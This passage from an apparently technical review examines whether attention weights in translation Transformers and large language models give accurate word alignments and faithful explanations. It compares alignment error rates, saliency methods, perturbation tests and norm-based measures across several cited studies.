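| Attention, model's own translations | 27.4% | 33.6% | 50.2% |
| Plain saliency, reference translations | 33.1% | 47.5% | 77.7% |
| Smoothed saliency, reference translations | 27.3% | 31.4% | 36.4% |

Timing does not seem to be the Transformer's main problem. If it were, the model's AER should drop sharply on its own translations, where the next word is usually the one it was about to predict. The AER drops by only three points, compared with eleven for the convolutional model and nine for the recurrent one. This comparison is rough because the links for the models' own translations came from an automatic aligner. The Transformer's attention was also more concentrated than the convolutional model's, with an average entropy of 1.73 compared with 2.09, so concentrated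 attention does not guarantee accurate links.

Their alternative is saliency, a score computed from gradients. For target word $i$ and the embedding $x_j$ of source word $j$, it is

$$\psi_{ij} = \frac{\partial\, p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}{\partial x_j} \cdot x_j$$

The gradient is how fast the probability of $y_i$ changes as the embedding changes. The formula includes $y_i$, so the scores depend on the target word, which solves the timing problem. A score is negative when the source word makes the target word less likely.

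Plain saliency performed very poorly on the Transformer, with an AER of 77.7%. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and it can be close to zero when the model is almost certain of a word. Ding and colleagues therefore added random noise to the embeddings, repeated the calculation 30 times and averaged the scores. This cut the AER to 36.4%. Applying the same noise to attention made its alignments slightly worse, so the improvement didn't come from smoothing alone. They tuned the noise settings on 30 of the 508 test sentences, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

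The more serious weakness is in the comparison with attention. The 53.4% comes from the final layer, but the fifth layer in the Garg study had 32.6%, which is better than smoothed saliency. Ding and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that saliency clearly beats attention from the final layer, but not that it beats attention from the best layer.

The architectures ranked in the same order with less training data. From Romanian to English, with 0.4 million training pairs instead of 1.9 million, attention had an AER of 40.9% in the convolutional model, 47.1% in the recurrent one and 51.6% in the Transformer. Smoothed saliency, with links merged from convolutional models trained in both directions, had an AER of 27.2%, about the same as GIZA++ (27.9%) and better than fast-align (32.1%).

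### The one-step shift

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, solved the timing problem using nothing but attention weights. At step $i$, the decoder reads in the previous word, $y_{i-1}$, and outputs $y_i$. In the lower layers, the decoder's vector still mostly represents the word it has just read. Chen and colleagues reasoned that attention in those layers would find the source of that word, not of the next one. To align $y_i$, they therefore used the weights from step $i+1$, when $y_i$ is the input:

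$$\text{link}(y_i) = \arg\max_j \; \alpha_{i+1,\,j}$$

For example, a model might translate "das Haus ist klein" as "the house is small". At the step that outputs "house", the decoder's input is "the" and a lower layer attends to "das", so the usual method would link "house" to "das". One step later, the input is "house" and the layer attends to "Haus", so the shifted method correctly links "house" to "Haus". Luong, Pham and Manning had used a similar convention in 2015 for some of their recurrent models.

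The German-English results fit this explanation neatly. The two columns of AERs below come from different trained models with six decoder layers each:

| Decoder layer | Linking weights to the output word (Garg and colleagues) | Linking weights to the input word (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 90.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 80.5% |
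| 6 (top) | 56.3% | 81.5% |

The lower layers in the first study were probably aligning quite well, but one word behind, which made them look useless. Averaging all the layers therefore mixes alignments for the last word with alignments for the next, which is another reason it fails. Even with the shift, averaging over the layers raised Chen and colleagues' AER from 20.9% to 54.7%.

They checked the explanation by training a small network to recover the two words from the decoder's vectors. It identified the input word more than 98% of the time at every layer, but the output word at most 83.5% of the time at any layer.

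Researchers can choose which layer to take word links from without using human annotations. Chen and colleagues trained one model from German to English and another from English to German, then looked for the pair of layers whose links agreed most closely. They found the third layer in both models, which also gave the best links on the human-annotated test set.

The resulting AER of 20.9% is about the same as the 21.0% that Zenkel and colleagues published for GIZA++, and much better than their 28.4% for fast-align. In Chen and colleagues' own runs, GIZA++ did somewhat better, at 18.8%. Merging the links from both translation directions made the two methods almost equal, at 17.9% for attention and 17.8% for GIZA++. In a single direction, shifted attention was further behind GIZA++ for some other languages, with 17.1% against 7.1% from French to English and 28.1% against 19.6% from Chinese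 to English.

This is the best evidence that an ordinary Transformer's attention weights contain good word alignments, and it suggests that Li and colleagues judged attention too harshly. But it also counts against treating those alignments as a record of which source words influenced each translated word. The model computes the weights that align "house" with "Haus" after it has written "house", while predicting the next word, so those weights can't have affected the choice of "house".

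### Training a model to align

Another option is to train the attention weights to match an alignment. As Garg and colleagues recount, several groups did this with recurrent models from 2016 on, using links from statistical aligners as labels. The method, often called guided attention, adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}}$$

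The alignment term is large when the weights are far from the aligner's links, and $\lambda$ scales this term. Garg and colleagues write that these efforts improved translation significantly when training data was scarce but only modestly with millions of sentence pairs, and that the alignments were not significantly better than those of the statistical tools.

Their own version trains just one head of a Transformer, which they picked arbitrarily from the second-highest layer. The labels can come from the model's own averaged attention in that layer, so the method doesn't need an external aligner. They also let the alignment part of the training see the whole target sentence. This takes a separate pass through the decoder, because a model that could see the next word would have nothing to predict. For a large German-to-English model, the results were:

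| Training | AER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 66.8% | 33.1 |
| One head trained on the model's own links | 31.1% | 33.1 |
| The same, with the whole target sentence visible | 21.2% | 33.2 |
| The same, with GIZA++ links as labels | 17.5% | 33.1 |

GIZA++ itself had an AER of 19.0%, so the trained head overtook the tool that supplied its labels.

The AER fell by 49 points and translation quality didn't change. A head that has learned to align is useful for tasks such as carrying a hyperlink or bold type over to the right words of a translation, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary model translates. The loss rewards the head for matching the labels whether or not the rest of the network uses its output. Garg and colleagues supervised only one head so that the model could rely on the others if that worked better. In the two best versions, the head also uses later target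 words to align, and these are not available when the model translates.

The 66.8% error rate for the untrained head's layer is about twice that of the same layer in Garg and colleagues' smaller model. In the reverse direction, the AER was lowest, at 42.7%, in the fifth pass through the training data, and was 66.5% in the finished model. More training on translation can evidently make a layer's alignments worse. Chen and colleagues' observations may explain this. As their model improved, its fourth layer switched from aligning the input word to aligning the output word, and late in training the top layer became worse at aligning the output word.

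Zenkel and colleagues didn't use alignment labels. They froze a trained Transformer and added one attention layer on top, which had to predict the next word from only its weighted mix of source vectors. Unlike an ordinary decoder layer, the added layer has no residual connection to carry the target prefix around the attention weights, so it can predict well only if its weights fall on useful source words. This lowered the German-to-English AER from 66.5% to 31.5%.

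They then adjusted the weights for each target word by gradient descent to make the correct word more probable. Three small steps from the layer's own weights lowered the AER to 26.6%. The same procedure gave an AER of 65.9% when it started from random weights, and different random starts led to different alignments. The method therefore works only when the starting weights are already roughly correct.

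### Alignments from the encoder alone

Newer work suggests that attention may not be the best source of alignments in a translation model. *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025) uses only the encoder of NLLB, a multilingual translation model, and ignores the decoder and its attention weights. It runs the source sentence and its translation through the encoder separately, then computes the similarity between each source vector and each translation vector. A softmax in each direction turns the similarities into probabilities, and two words are linked if their probability exceeds a small threshold in both directions.

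Without any training on alignments, TransAlign had alignment error rates of 17.7% for English-German, 6.8% for English-French and 20.6% for English-Romanian. Across eight language pairs, it was best in four, and an aligner built on a multilingual sentence encoder was best in the other four. TransAlign is stronger on words that carry meaning, and it was best in six of the eight pairs when very common words such as articles were left out.

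Ebing and colleagues describe the alignments that others have extracted from Transformer attention as poor. That is too sweeping, since Chen and colleagues' merged links had an AER of 17.9% for German-English, very close to TransAlign's figure, though the two come from separate experiments. TransAlign's advantage is practical, since it doesn't require choosing a head, a step or a translation direction. Its success is evidence only about word correspondence. Two words get similar vectors because they mean similar things, and they would even if the decoder ignored one of them.

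### Alignment heads in large language models

Most large language models have no encoder or cross-attention. To translate, they take the source sentence as part of a prompt and continue the text. Each self-attention head spreads its weights over all the text so far, including the instruction, the source sentence and the target prefix.

Averaging attention over layers also fails to recover word alignments from language models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) plots the attention of a language model fine-tuned for translation, averaged over its 32 layers, for the sentence "Heute gehe ich in den Park". Nearly every token of the English translation attends most to the same source token, "in". Other researchers had already found that language models tend to collect information at a few such tokens, which later predictions attend to heavily.

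Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, found that every language model they studied has a small set of attention heads that map source tokens to target tokens. These heads were largely the same across language pairs.

Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, use alignment heads for live speech translation. Their system translates while the speaker is still talking, so it must detect when a draft word depends on source words that are not yet reliable. To find alignment heads in the language model Gemma-4, they used GPT-5-mini to link words in a set of translations to their source words. They scored each of 336 heads by how often its most attended source token was one of the linked ones, and kept the best eight for each language pair. On separate English-German examples, the eight heads combined pointed to a linked token 90.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all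 336 combined.

Even so, only a small part of the attention went to the source. On 78 test prompts, an average of 9% went to source tokens that the system could already use and 8% to source tokens that it could not use yet. The other parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the translation so far, received 81%, and the current draft received 2%. The heads work as aligners because the system compares only the weights on the source tokens and picks the highest. If a head gives 0.10 to the right source word, 0.07 to the rest of the source and 0.83 to everything else, the link is still correct. In an encoder-decoder model, the same head would spread all its weight over the source, so the right word would get a much larger weight.

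Better alignment made little difference to the translations. In a separate English-German run, the system scored 0.885 on an automatic quality measure with all 336 heads and 0.879 with only the best eight, whose main benefit was speed.

Results like these show that some attention weights track word correspondence very closely. They don't show that attention in general does, because the researchers chose the heads for that property. The eight heads are about 2% of the 336, so someone who plots a head at random will probably get one of the others. The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' third layer. In both cases, the selection relied on outside evidence about alignment, either links from another model or agreement between two translation models. Without such evidence, someone with a new model can't tell which attention weights to trust.

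The selected heads seem to matter for translation, at least in language models. When Liu and colleagues disabled the alignment heads, translation quality dropped sharply, while disabling random other heads had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than a low AER because it comes from changing the model. But the experiment tested whole heads, and a head can be essential to translation even if not every weight in it measures the influence of one source word on one target word.

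Attention heads also have important functions besides finding the right source word. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) ran misleading prompts, replaced the outputs of individual heads with their averages from correctly set-up translation prompts, and measured how far this restored the right prediction. Fewer than 1% of the heads had a large effect. One group mattered for preserving the meaning of the source, and a mostly separate group mattered for writing in the right language. Disabling the second group left the model unable to translate into the requested language, even though the role of these heads doesn't require linking any target word to a source word.

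## Whether attention weights show which source words drove the output

A low alignment error rate (AER) is evidence of word correspondence, but testing whether a source word influenced the output requires changing the model or its input and checking whether the output changes.

### A perfect alignment can be an unfaithful explanation

An explanation can be plausible (look right to a person) without being at all faithful (reflecting what the model used). Suppose one head of a Transformer aligns words so well that its AER is 0. Suppose we then replace the matrix that projects this head's output back into the network ($W_O^m$ in the cross-attention equation) with zeros. The head still computes the same weights, so its AER is still 0 and its heatmap still looks perfect, but the heatmap explains nothing about the translation because nothing the head computes can reach the output.

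A milder version of this happens in ordinary models. In Chen and colleagues' Transformer, the attention weights that best align an output word with the source come from the step after the model generates that word.

An explanation can also be faithful and look wrong. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2021) examines models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the data, words about animals and the outdoors are more common in pairs where one sentence does follow from the other. A model could use this pattern, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight "dog" where a human sees no reason to. The attention weights only loosely matched the words that annotators highlighted. This makes the weights implausible, but they could still accurately reflect a model that relies on clues a human would not use.

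Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, reject alignment error rate (AER) as a measure of faithfulness because a good explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct choices. Word links marked by humans only show what a correct choice would be based on. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

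### The 2019 dispute over text classifiers

Much of the debate about faithfulness has concerned text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) describe a recurrent model that gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a lot of attention on "waste" in "what a waste of time". Very different weights, with the attention on "was", also gave 0.01. Across their datasets, the weights of recurrent models correlated only weakly with gradient-based scores of word importance. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. The results tentatively favored attention, but in many cases neither removal changed the classifier's decision.

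Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of other weights doesn't refute the original ones, since attention offers *an* explanation, not the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Some of the classifiers also hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, a model with all weights fixed to be equal had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. Changing the weights in such a model can't show much about attention in general.

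These results don't transfer directly to translation, for three reasons:

- A two-class model boils a text down to one number. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, and there are many ways to weight 179 values and get the same result. A translation model has to pick one word out of tens of thousands.
- Attention clearly matters in translation, as the large BLEU gain in Bahdanau and colleagues' experiments shows.
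- A translation model also has the target prefix, which a classifier lacks. If the output stays the same after the weights change, the word may have come from the prefix.

Jain and Wallace exclude translation in a footnote. The results vary even among the tasks they did study. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained models to produce the same outputs with different attention, which worked for classification but not for question answering or inference between sentences.

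### Seven ways to change a translation model's weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, extended this question to translation. They trained a recurrent German-English model with one set of attention weights per step. In their opening example, the model translates "und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen" as "and we want to make this material accessible to everyone". When it outputs "accessible", most of the attention is on "verfügbar", the correct source word. The model still output "accessible" when they gave "verfügbar" a weight of zero and "alle" ("everyone") the highest weight.

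To see how common this is, they changed the attention weights at every step of a test set for which the model had generated 139,465 tokens, one step at a time, leaving the rest of the translation unchanged. They counted how often the model's top-ranked word stayed the same, separately for content words and function words such as "the" and "is". Punctuation and the end-of-sentence token were grouped with the function words.

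| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them so that another source word has the highest | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the highest | 52% | 15% |
| *At least one of the three changes above* | *68%* | *21%* |
| Set them all to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Use only the encoder's final state | 20% | 2% |
| Give all the weight to the top source word | 71% | 83% |
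| Keep the highest and make the others equal | 86% | 86% |

Moradi and colleagues meant only the first three changes to produce contradictory explanations. They used the other four to see which properties of the weights the decoder depends on.

Function words stayed the same much more often than content words, and Moradi and colleagues think this is because function words depend more on the target prefix. The results for individual words support this. The ending "'t", as in "don't", stayed the same in 96% of cases, and "be" in 91%. The content words that most often stayed the same include "bit", "course" and "thank", and "states" did so in 73% of cases. Many of these are easy to guess from the words before them, as in "a little bit", "of course" and "united states".

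In the row for zero weights, the 9% of function words that stayed the same were all commas. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to the decoder being very good at predicting commas without the source. The model wrote about 95,000 function words, so 9% is roughly 8,500, and its translations contained 8,582 commas. Nearly every comma therefore stayed the same, and no other word did, not even "'t". The most likely explanation, though, is that the model writes a comma whenever its context vector is all zeros. It never saw such a vector in training, so this result can't show how much function words normally depend on the source.

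The model still produced the end-of-sentence token under at least one of the three contradictory changes in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some hidden units track the translation's length, and they warn against using attention to explain why a translation stopped too soon. The prefix alone may explain most of the 94%. The model produced 6,748 end-of-sentence tokens and 7,137 full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, so the end usually came right after a punctuation mark that made it easy to predict. The warning may still be right, but the 94% figure is weak evidence for it because most of those endings were normal.

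### What an unchanged word proves

The argument from these results to the conclusion that attention is unreliable as an explanation has two premises:

1. If the attention weights explain the model's choice of a word, then weights that point to a different source word should lead to a different choice.
2. For 68% of function words and 21% of content words, weights that point elsewhere lead to the same choice.
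3. So for those words, the attention weights do not explain the choice.

The first premise is doubtful because a model can have more than one sufficient source for a word. Suppose two encoder states each contain enough information to produce "accessible", and the model gives one of them a weight of 0.9. If someone removes that weight, the model can get the word from the other state. The first state may still have supplied the information originally, even though it wasn't necessary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) similarly objects that, in the classifier experiments, one can't tell whether very different weights are a counterexample or a second good explanation without knowing which explanations are reasonable for the text.

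How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If someone wants to know whether a source word was necessary, and deleting it leaves the translation unchanged, that is strong evidence against the heatmap. It is weaker evidence for someone tracing an error, who wants to know where the model got the wrong word.

The objection is weaker for function words. If "'t" comes from the target prefix, no second source word would explain it equally well. The heatmap doesn't include the prefix, so it will highlight some source word whether or not the source mattered.

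The second premise also needs qualifying, because making the weights equal doesn't shift attention to a different word. In a ten-word sentence, the source word that had the most attention still gets a tenth of it, which may be enough to produce the same output word. Removing the highest weight is a cleaner test, and it left 15% of content words and 52% of function words unchanged.

A more serious problem is that the experiment recorded only whether the first choice stayed the same. The probabilities behind it could have changed a lot. Jain and Wallace measured such changes with the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

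$$\text{TVD}(p, p') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{w} |p(w) - p'(w)|$$

Suppose the model gives "accessible", "available" and "open" probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 with the original attention weights, and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 with the new ones. "Accessible" is still the first choice, so a count of changed words leaves out this large effect, though the total variation distance is 0.55. The count can also include very small effects, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two words with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40.

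Changing attention at one step at a time also leaves the earlier output words intact. The model may not need the source to write "of" after "a lot", but it probably needed the source to write "a lot". The 68% therefore doesn't mean that the model could still write two thirds of its function words if its attention missed the right source words throughout the sentence.

For the other 79% of content words, none of the three changes preserved the output. Moradi and colleagues point out that they tried only a few of the possible weights, so contradictory weights may exist for more words. It would also be wrong to call the attention faithful for all 79%, because unusual weights may produce a context vector that disrupts the decoder and changes the output word, whether or not the original weights were a good explanation.

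Two other rows of the table are better evidence in favor of attention. 83% of content words stayed the same when the model kept only the most attended encoder state, and 85% changed when that state was removed. These groups overlap by at least 68% of content words (83 + 85 − 100), and for those words the top state was both sufficient and necessary. For function words, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 19%.

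For most content words in this model, the highest weight identified the encoder state that the prediction depended on. The exact sizes of the other weights mattered much less, since 86% of content words stayed the same when those weights were made equal. A difference between two of these smaller weights, such as 0.08 and 0.04, probably had no effect on the output word.

These figures come from a single small recurrent model. In a Transformer, changing one head's weights leaves dozens of other heads in place.

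### Training a model to depend on its attention

In their 2021 paper, Moradi and colleagues turned the test into a score:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of output tokens that change under all three tests}}{\text{number of output tokens}}$$

The tests are the same three contradictory changes, except that they shuffled the weights several times and counted a token as changed if any of the shuffles changed it. They then tried to raise the score by adding a penalty to the training loss. In simplified form, the new loss is

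$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \lambda_k \log p(\hat{y}_i \mid y_{<i}, x, \alpha_i^{(k)})$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the word the model chooses with its normal weights, and $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ are the weights after change $k$. The penalty falls when the altered weights make the original word less likely. Training with the penalty from the start worked badly, so they first trained the model normally and then added it.

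They also trained a model to have sharper attention, to see whether that would make it more faithful. The German-English results were:

| Training | Score for content words | Score for function words | BLEU | Attention entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76% | 32% | 24.85 | 0.29 |
| With the faithfulness penalty | 89% | 86% | 25.21 | 0.32 |
| With a penalty for spread-out attention | 76% | 33% | – | 0.14 |

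The entropy column is attention entropy divided by its maximum for the sentence length. Halving it did not improve faithfulness, and the most faithful model had slightly more diffuse attention than the normal one. A sharp heatmap is easier to read but no more reliable as a guide to which source words the model used. The Czech-English results were similar, and sharper attention lowered the score for content words from 78% to 73%.

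The improvement from the faithfulness penalty may not mean that the model relies more on the right source word in normal use, because Moradi and colleagues trained it on the tests they used to score it. The model could have learned only to write a different word whenever its context vector is unusual. Training on shuffled weights alone raised the share of function words that change under equal weights from 48% to 97%, so the model learned more than a response to shuffling. But equal weights also produce an unusual context vector, so this result doesn't rule out that explanation.

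The translations are some evidence that the change was real. The normal model translated "es ist alles hier" ("it's all here") as "it's all right", and changing the attention weights did not alter that output. "Right" often follows "it's all", so the model was probably relying on the words it had already produced. The model trained with the penalty produced "it's all here". In cases like this, a word that stays the same however the weights are changed could be a useful warning that the model did not use the source.

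Moradi and colleagues avoided Transformers because different attention heads may differ in faithfulness. They expect larger models to be less faithful by this measure, since a decoder that better predicts the next word from the prefix relies less on attention.

### Attention falls on encoder states, not words

The experiments above test whether the output depends on an encoder state. A heatmap labels each state with the source word at its position, which adds the assumption that the state mainly represents that word. But the encoder combines information from different positions (context mixing), so a word's state can also carry information about its neighbors.

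This gives another possible explanation for the "accessible" example. One of the encoder's two networks reads the German sentence from right to left, so it reads "verfügbar" just before "alle". The state at "alle" may therefore contain much of the information needed to produce "accessible". If so, the two heatmaps contradict each other only because of their labels. The decoder could have used information about "verfügbar" both times, first from the word's own state and then from the state next to it.

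The German-English model that Koehn and Knowles found to be off by one is probably a case of the same thing.

Recurrent models mix context only to a limited extent. When Moradi and colleagues' model had only the encoder's final state, it kept just 2% of its content words, so information about a word evidently doesn't spread evenly across the sentence. A Transformer encoder may mix context more widely, because self-attention lets every position take information directly from every other position in each layer.

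A heatmap therefore shows which source words drove the output only if the weights show which encoder states the decoder used and each of those states mainly represents its own word. The first condition can fail even when the encoder states don't mix information from different words. For example, a high weight may fall on a state whose value vector is close to zero, so that little information from the source reaches the decoder.

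### Measuring both links in speech models

Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested the two links separately. Their models transcribe recorded English or Italian speech or translate it into the other language. The decoder is a Transformer with ordinary cross-attention. The encoder combines self-attention with convolutions, which mix information from neighboring positions.

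To measure which parts of the recording mattered for each output token, they blanked out random parts 20,000 times and recorded how much the model's output probabilities changed. Parts whose removal caused large changes got high saliency scores. They then did the same with the encoder states, setting random ones to zero. Comparing attention with this second set of scores excludes the effect of context mixing in the encoder.

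With attention averaged over heads and layers, the correlations were:

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Attention and input saliency | Attention and encoder-state saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing English | 125 million | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Transcribing English | 878 million | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Transcribing Italian | 878 million | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| English to Italian | 878 million | 0.55 | 0.68 |
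| Italian to English | 878 million | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Attention matched the saliency of the encoder states better than the saliency of the recording, as one would expect if context mixing is part of the problem. But the match was far from perfect even for the encoder states, so context mixing isn't the whole problem.

Papi and colleagues summarize these results by saying that attention captures about 50% of input relevance and at best 52 to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are correlation coefficients written as shares. The usual way to turn a correlation into a share is to square it, which gives the proportion of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Squaring turns 0.5 into 25% and the range of 0.52 to 0.75 into 27 to 56%, so "half explanation" is a generous description.

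They also removed the parts of the recording that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. A higher score means that the method found more important parts. Attention scored 41.2 and full saliency maps 91.3, but the full maps also pick out sound frequencies, which attention weights can't do. The fairer comparison is with saliency maps reduced to points in time, which scored 52.9. By this test, attention is worse than saliency, but not dramatically. It is also much faster to compute. Running the smallest model, attention included, took about two and a half minutes, while computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours.

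Averaging the heads strengthened the correlation with input saliency here. In the top layer of the smallest model, single heads had correlations of 0.32 to 0.52, and the average of the heads reached 0.59. For word alignment in text models, averaging many heads usually makes the alignment worse. The difference makes sense because a good alignment needs only one head that finds the matching word, while a source position influences the output through all the heads. The best method for extracting an alignment from a Transformer may therefore measure influence poorly.

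The exact figures probably don't carry over from speech to text. A spoken word covers several encoder positions, and adjacent ones contain much the same sound, so attention can be slightly off, which would lower the correlation, and still fall on the right word. In transcription, the output also follows the order of the recording, so even attention that only kept track of the current position would show some correlation. This fits the finding that input correlations are lower for translation than for transcription of the same language. In text, attention should still describe the use of encoder states better than the use of the input, because text encoders mix context too.

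### Giving attention maps to a student model

Another way to compare explanations is to check whether they help someone predict what a model will do. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried a version of this with classifiers. They trained a simple model that processes each word separately, using word weights supplied from outside. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the recurrent model's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions using different attention weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter that the alternative weights lacked.

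Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to Transformers in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They used eight methods to map how much each source token matters for each target token in a trained translation model, the teacher. They then trained a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs, with the maps built into its attention. The best-performing version multiplied the student's attention scores by the map before the softmax.

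Two of the methods need explaining. Value Zeroing replaces one token's value vector with zeros, leaves the attention weights alone and measures how far the resulting representation moves:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal representation at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the one without token $j$'s value vector. Gradient times activation multiplies each encoder state by the gradient of the output with respect to that state.

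The German-English BLEU scores for some of the methods, with the map multiplied in, were:

| Map given to the student | Map in encoder self-attention | Map in cross-attention | Student imitating the teacher's own translations (map in encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 25.6 | 75.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 | 74.2 |
| Gradient times activation | 37.7 | 28.6 | 70.0 |
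| Plain gradient (saliency) | 33.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 |
| GradientSHAP, an averaged gradient method | 29.1 | 21.8 | 59.7 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that attention is one of the best explanations. Nourbakhsh and colleagues treat the last column as a test of faithfulness because, in that column, the student has to reproduce the teacher's output.

However, the maps contain information about the answer. The researchers need the finished translation to compute a map, and the student gets that map even at test time. The map can reveal roughly how long the translation is and which source word each target word comes from. That is why BLEU can rise by 20 points, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues say the scores are only good for ranking the methods. But the ranking has the same problem, because a map may help the student by revealing more about the translation rather than by showing more accurately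 what the teacher used.

This is more likely given where the maps help. The attention map helped only in the encoder, where the student can use information about the whole translation before producing the first word. In cross-attention it slightly lowered BLEU, even though the maps describe links between source and target tokens and so would seem to belong there. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest instead that the maps fail in cross-attention because they stop fitting once the student's translation departs from the expected one.

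They also trained a separate network to predict the maps from the source sentence and its translation. The better this network predicted a method's three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token, the more that method helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. The network had no access to the teacher's internals, so the most helpful maps were largely predictable from the two sentences alone, as word alignments are.

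Random attention maps lowered German-English BLEU to 23.0 and nearly diagonal ones to 21.6, so a map has to contain relevant information to help. Giving the student word links from a statistical aligner would be a stronger control. If those links helped as much as the teacher's attention, the test would be measuring word correspondence rather than faithfulness.

Attention also helped less than Value Zeroing when the maps came from a different teacher, the larger multilingual model mBART. Value Zeroing raised German-English BLEU from 26.1 to 51.4, while attention raised it only to 39.0. When the researchers added the attention map to the student's scores, averaged the two or replaced the scores with the map, BLEU fell below the score without any map. In mBART, the last source token got the highest attention for nearly every target token.

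## Attention to end-of-sentence tokens and punctuation, and how much the source contributes

Like mBART, many Transformers give the last source token the most attention at almost every step. Word correspondence can't explain this, since no English word translates the end of a German sentence. Two possible explanations would produce the same heatmap. The encoder state at that position may hold a summary of the whole source that the decoder uses at every step, or the position may contribute nothing, which makes it a harmless place to put weight.

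### Why a large weight can carry almost no information

An attention head sums value vectors multiplied by their weights, so a position whose value vector is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the output, whatever its weight.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the end-of-sentence token, whose vector has a length of 0.05, and 0.1 on "Haus", whose vector has a length of 2. The end-of-sentence token contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and "Haus" contributes one of length 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. "Haus" therefore contributes more than four times as much, though a heatmap would show nearly all the attention on the end-of-sentence token.

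Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length (norm) of what each position adds, after the head's output matrix $W_O$:

$$\left\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, W_O\, v_j \right\rVert$$

They first applied this to BERT, a language model with self-attention but no decoder. BERT's heads often give very large weights to the token that separates two passages. The vectors at this token were short, and shorter where the weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

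They then trained a German-English Transformer from five random starts and extracted word links from it. With the usual method, which matches the weights to the output word, the best layer had an alignment error rate (AER) of 47.7% using raw weights and 41.4% using norms. With the one-step shift that Chen and colleagues also used, which matches the weights to the input word, the AER was 29.8% using raw weights and 25.0% using norms. Norms also did better in a model with eight heads per layer instead of four.

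A large norm does not directly measure influence on the next word, though. The layer with the largest average norm had an AER of 25.0% for the input word, as good as the best layer, but 83.0% for the output word. In this model, that layer adds the most source information, but mostly about a word the decoder has already written.

### Final tokens and words that come from the prefix

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, investigated why models give so much weight to the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation ("final tokens" below). They used the same setup as Kobayashi and colleagues: a German-English model with six layers of four heads, 1.9 million training pairs from the European Parliament, and the 508 sentence pairs with human links.

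To measure how much a prediction depends on the source, they added a little random noise to every source embedding, with a standard deviation of 1% of the embedding's length. They did this $N$ times and computed the variance of the target word's probability:

$$C_S(y_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(p_n - \bar{p}\right)^2$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability of $y_i$ in noisy run $n$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over the runs. The prefix contribution $C_T$ is the same calculation with noise on the target prefix and a clean source. If four runs with a noisy source give probabilities of 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80, the source contribution is 0.00125. If four runs with a noisy prefix give 0.55, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.95, the prefix contribution is 0.02, or 16 times as much.

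Their main example comes from a speech that greets "ladies and gentlemen" and then thanks "Mr Burtone for his report". The prefix contributed heavily to the prediction of "gentlemen", and "ladies" had a high gradient-based saliency score. The model splits "Burtone" into three pieces. It predicted the first piece, "bur", almost entirely from the source, but also used the earlier pieces to predict the later ones. It predicted "by" in "begin by thanking" mainly from the prefix, where "begin" was the most salient word. The words that relied on the prefix were also the ones for which the model put a lot of attention on the final tokens.

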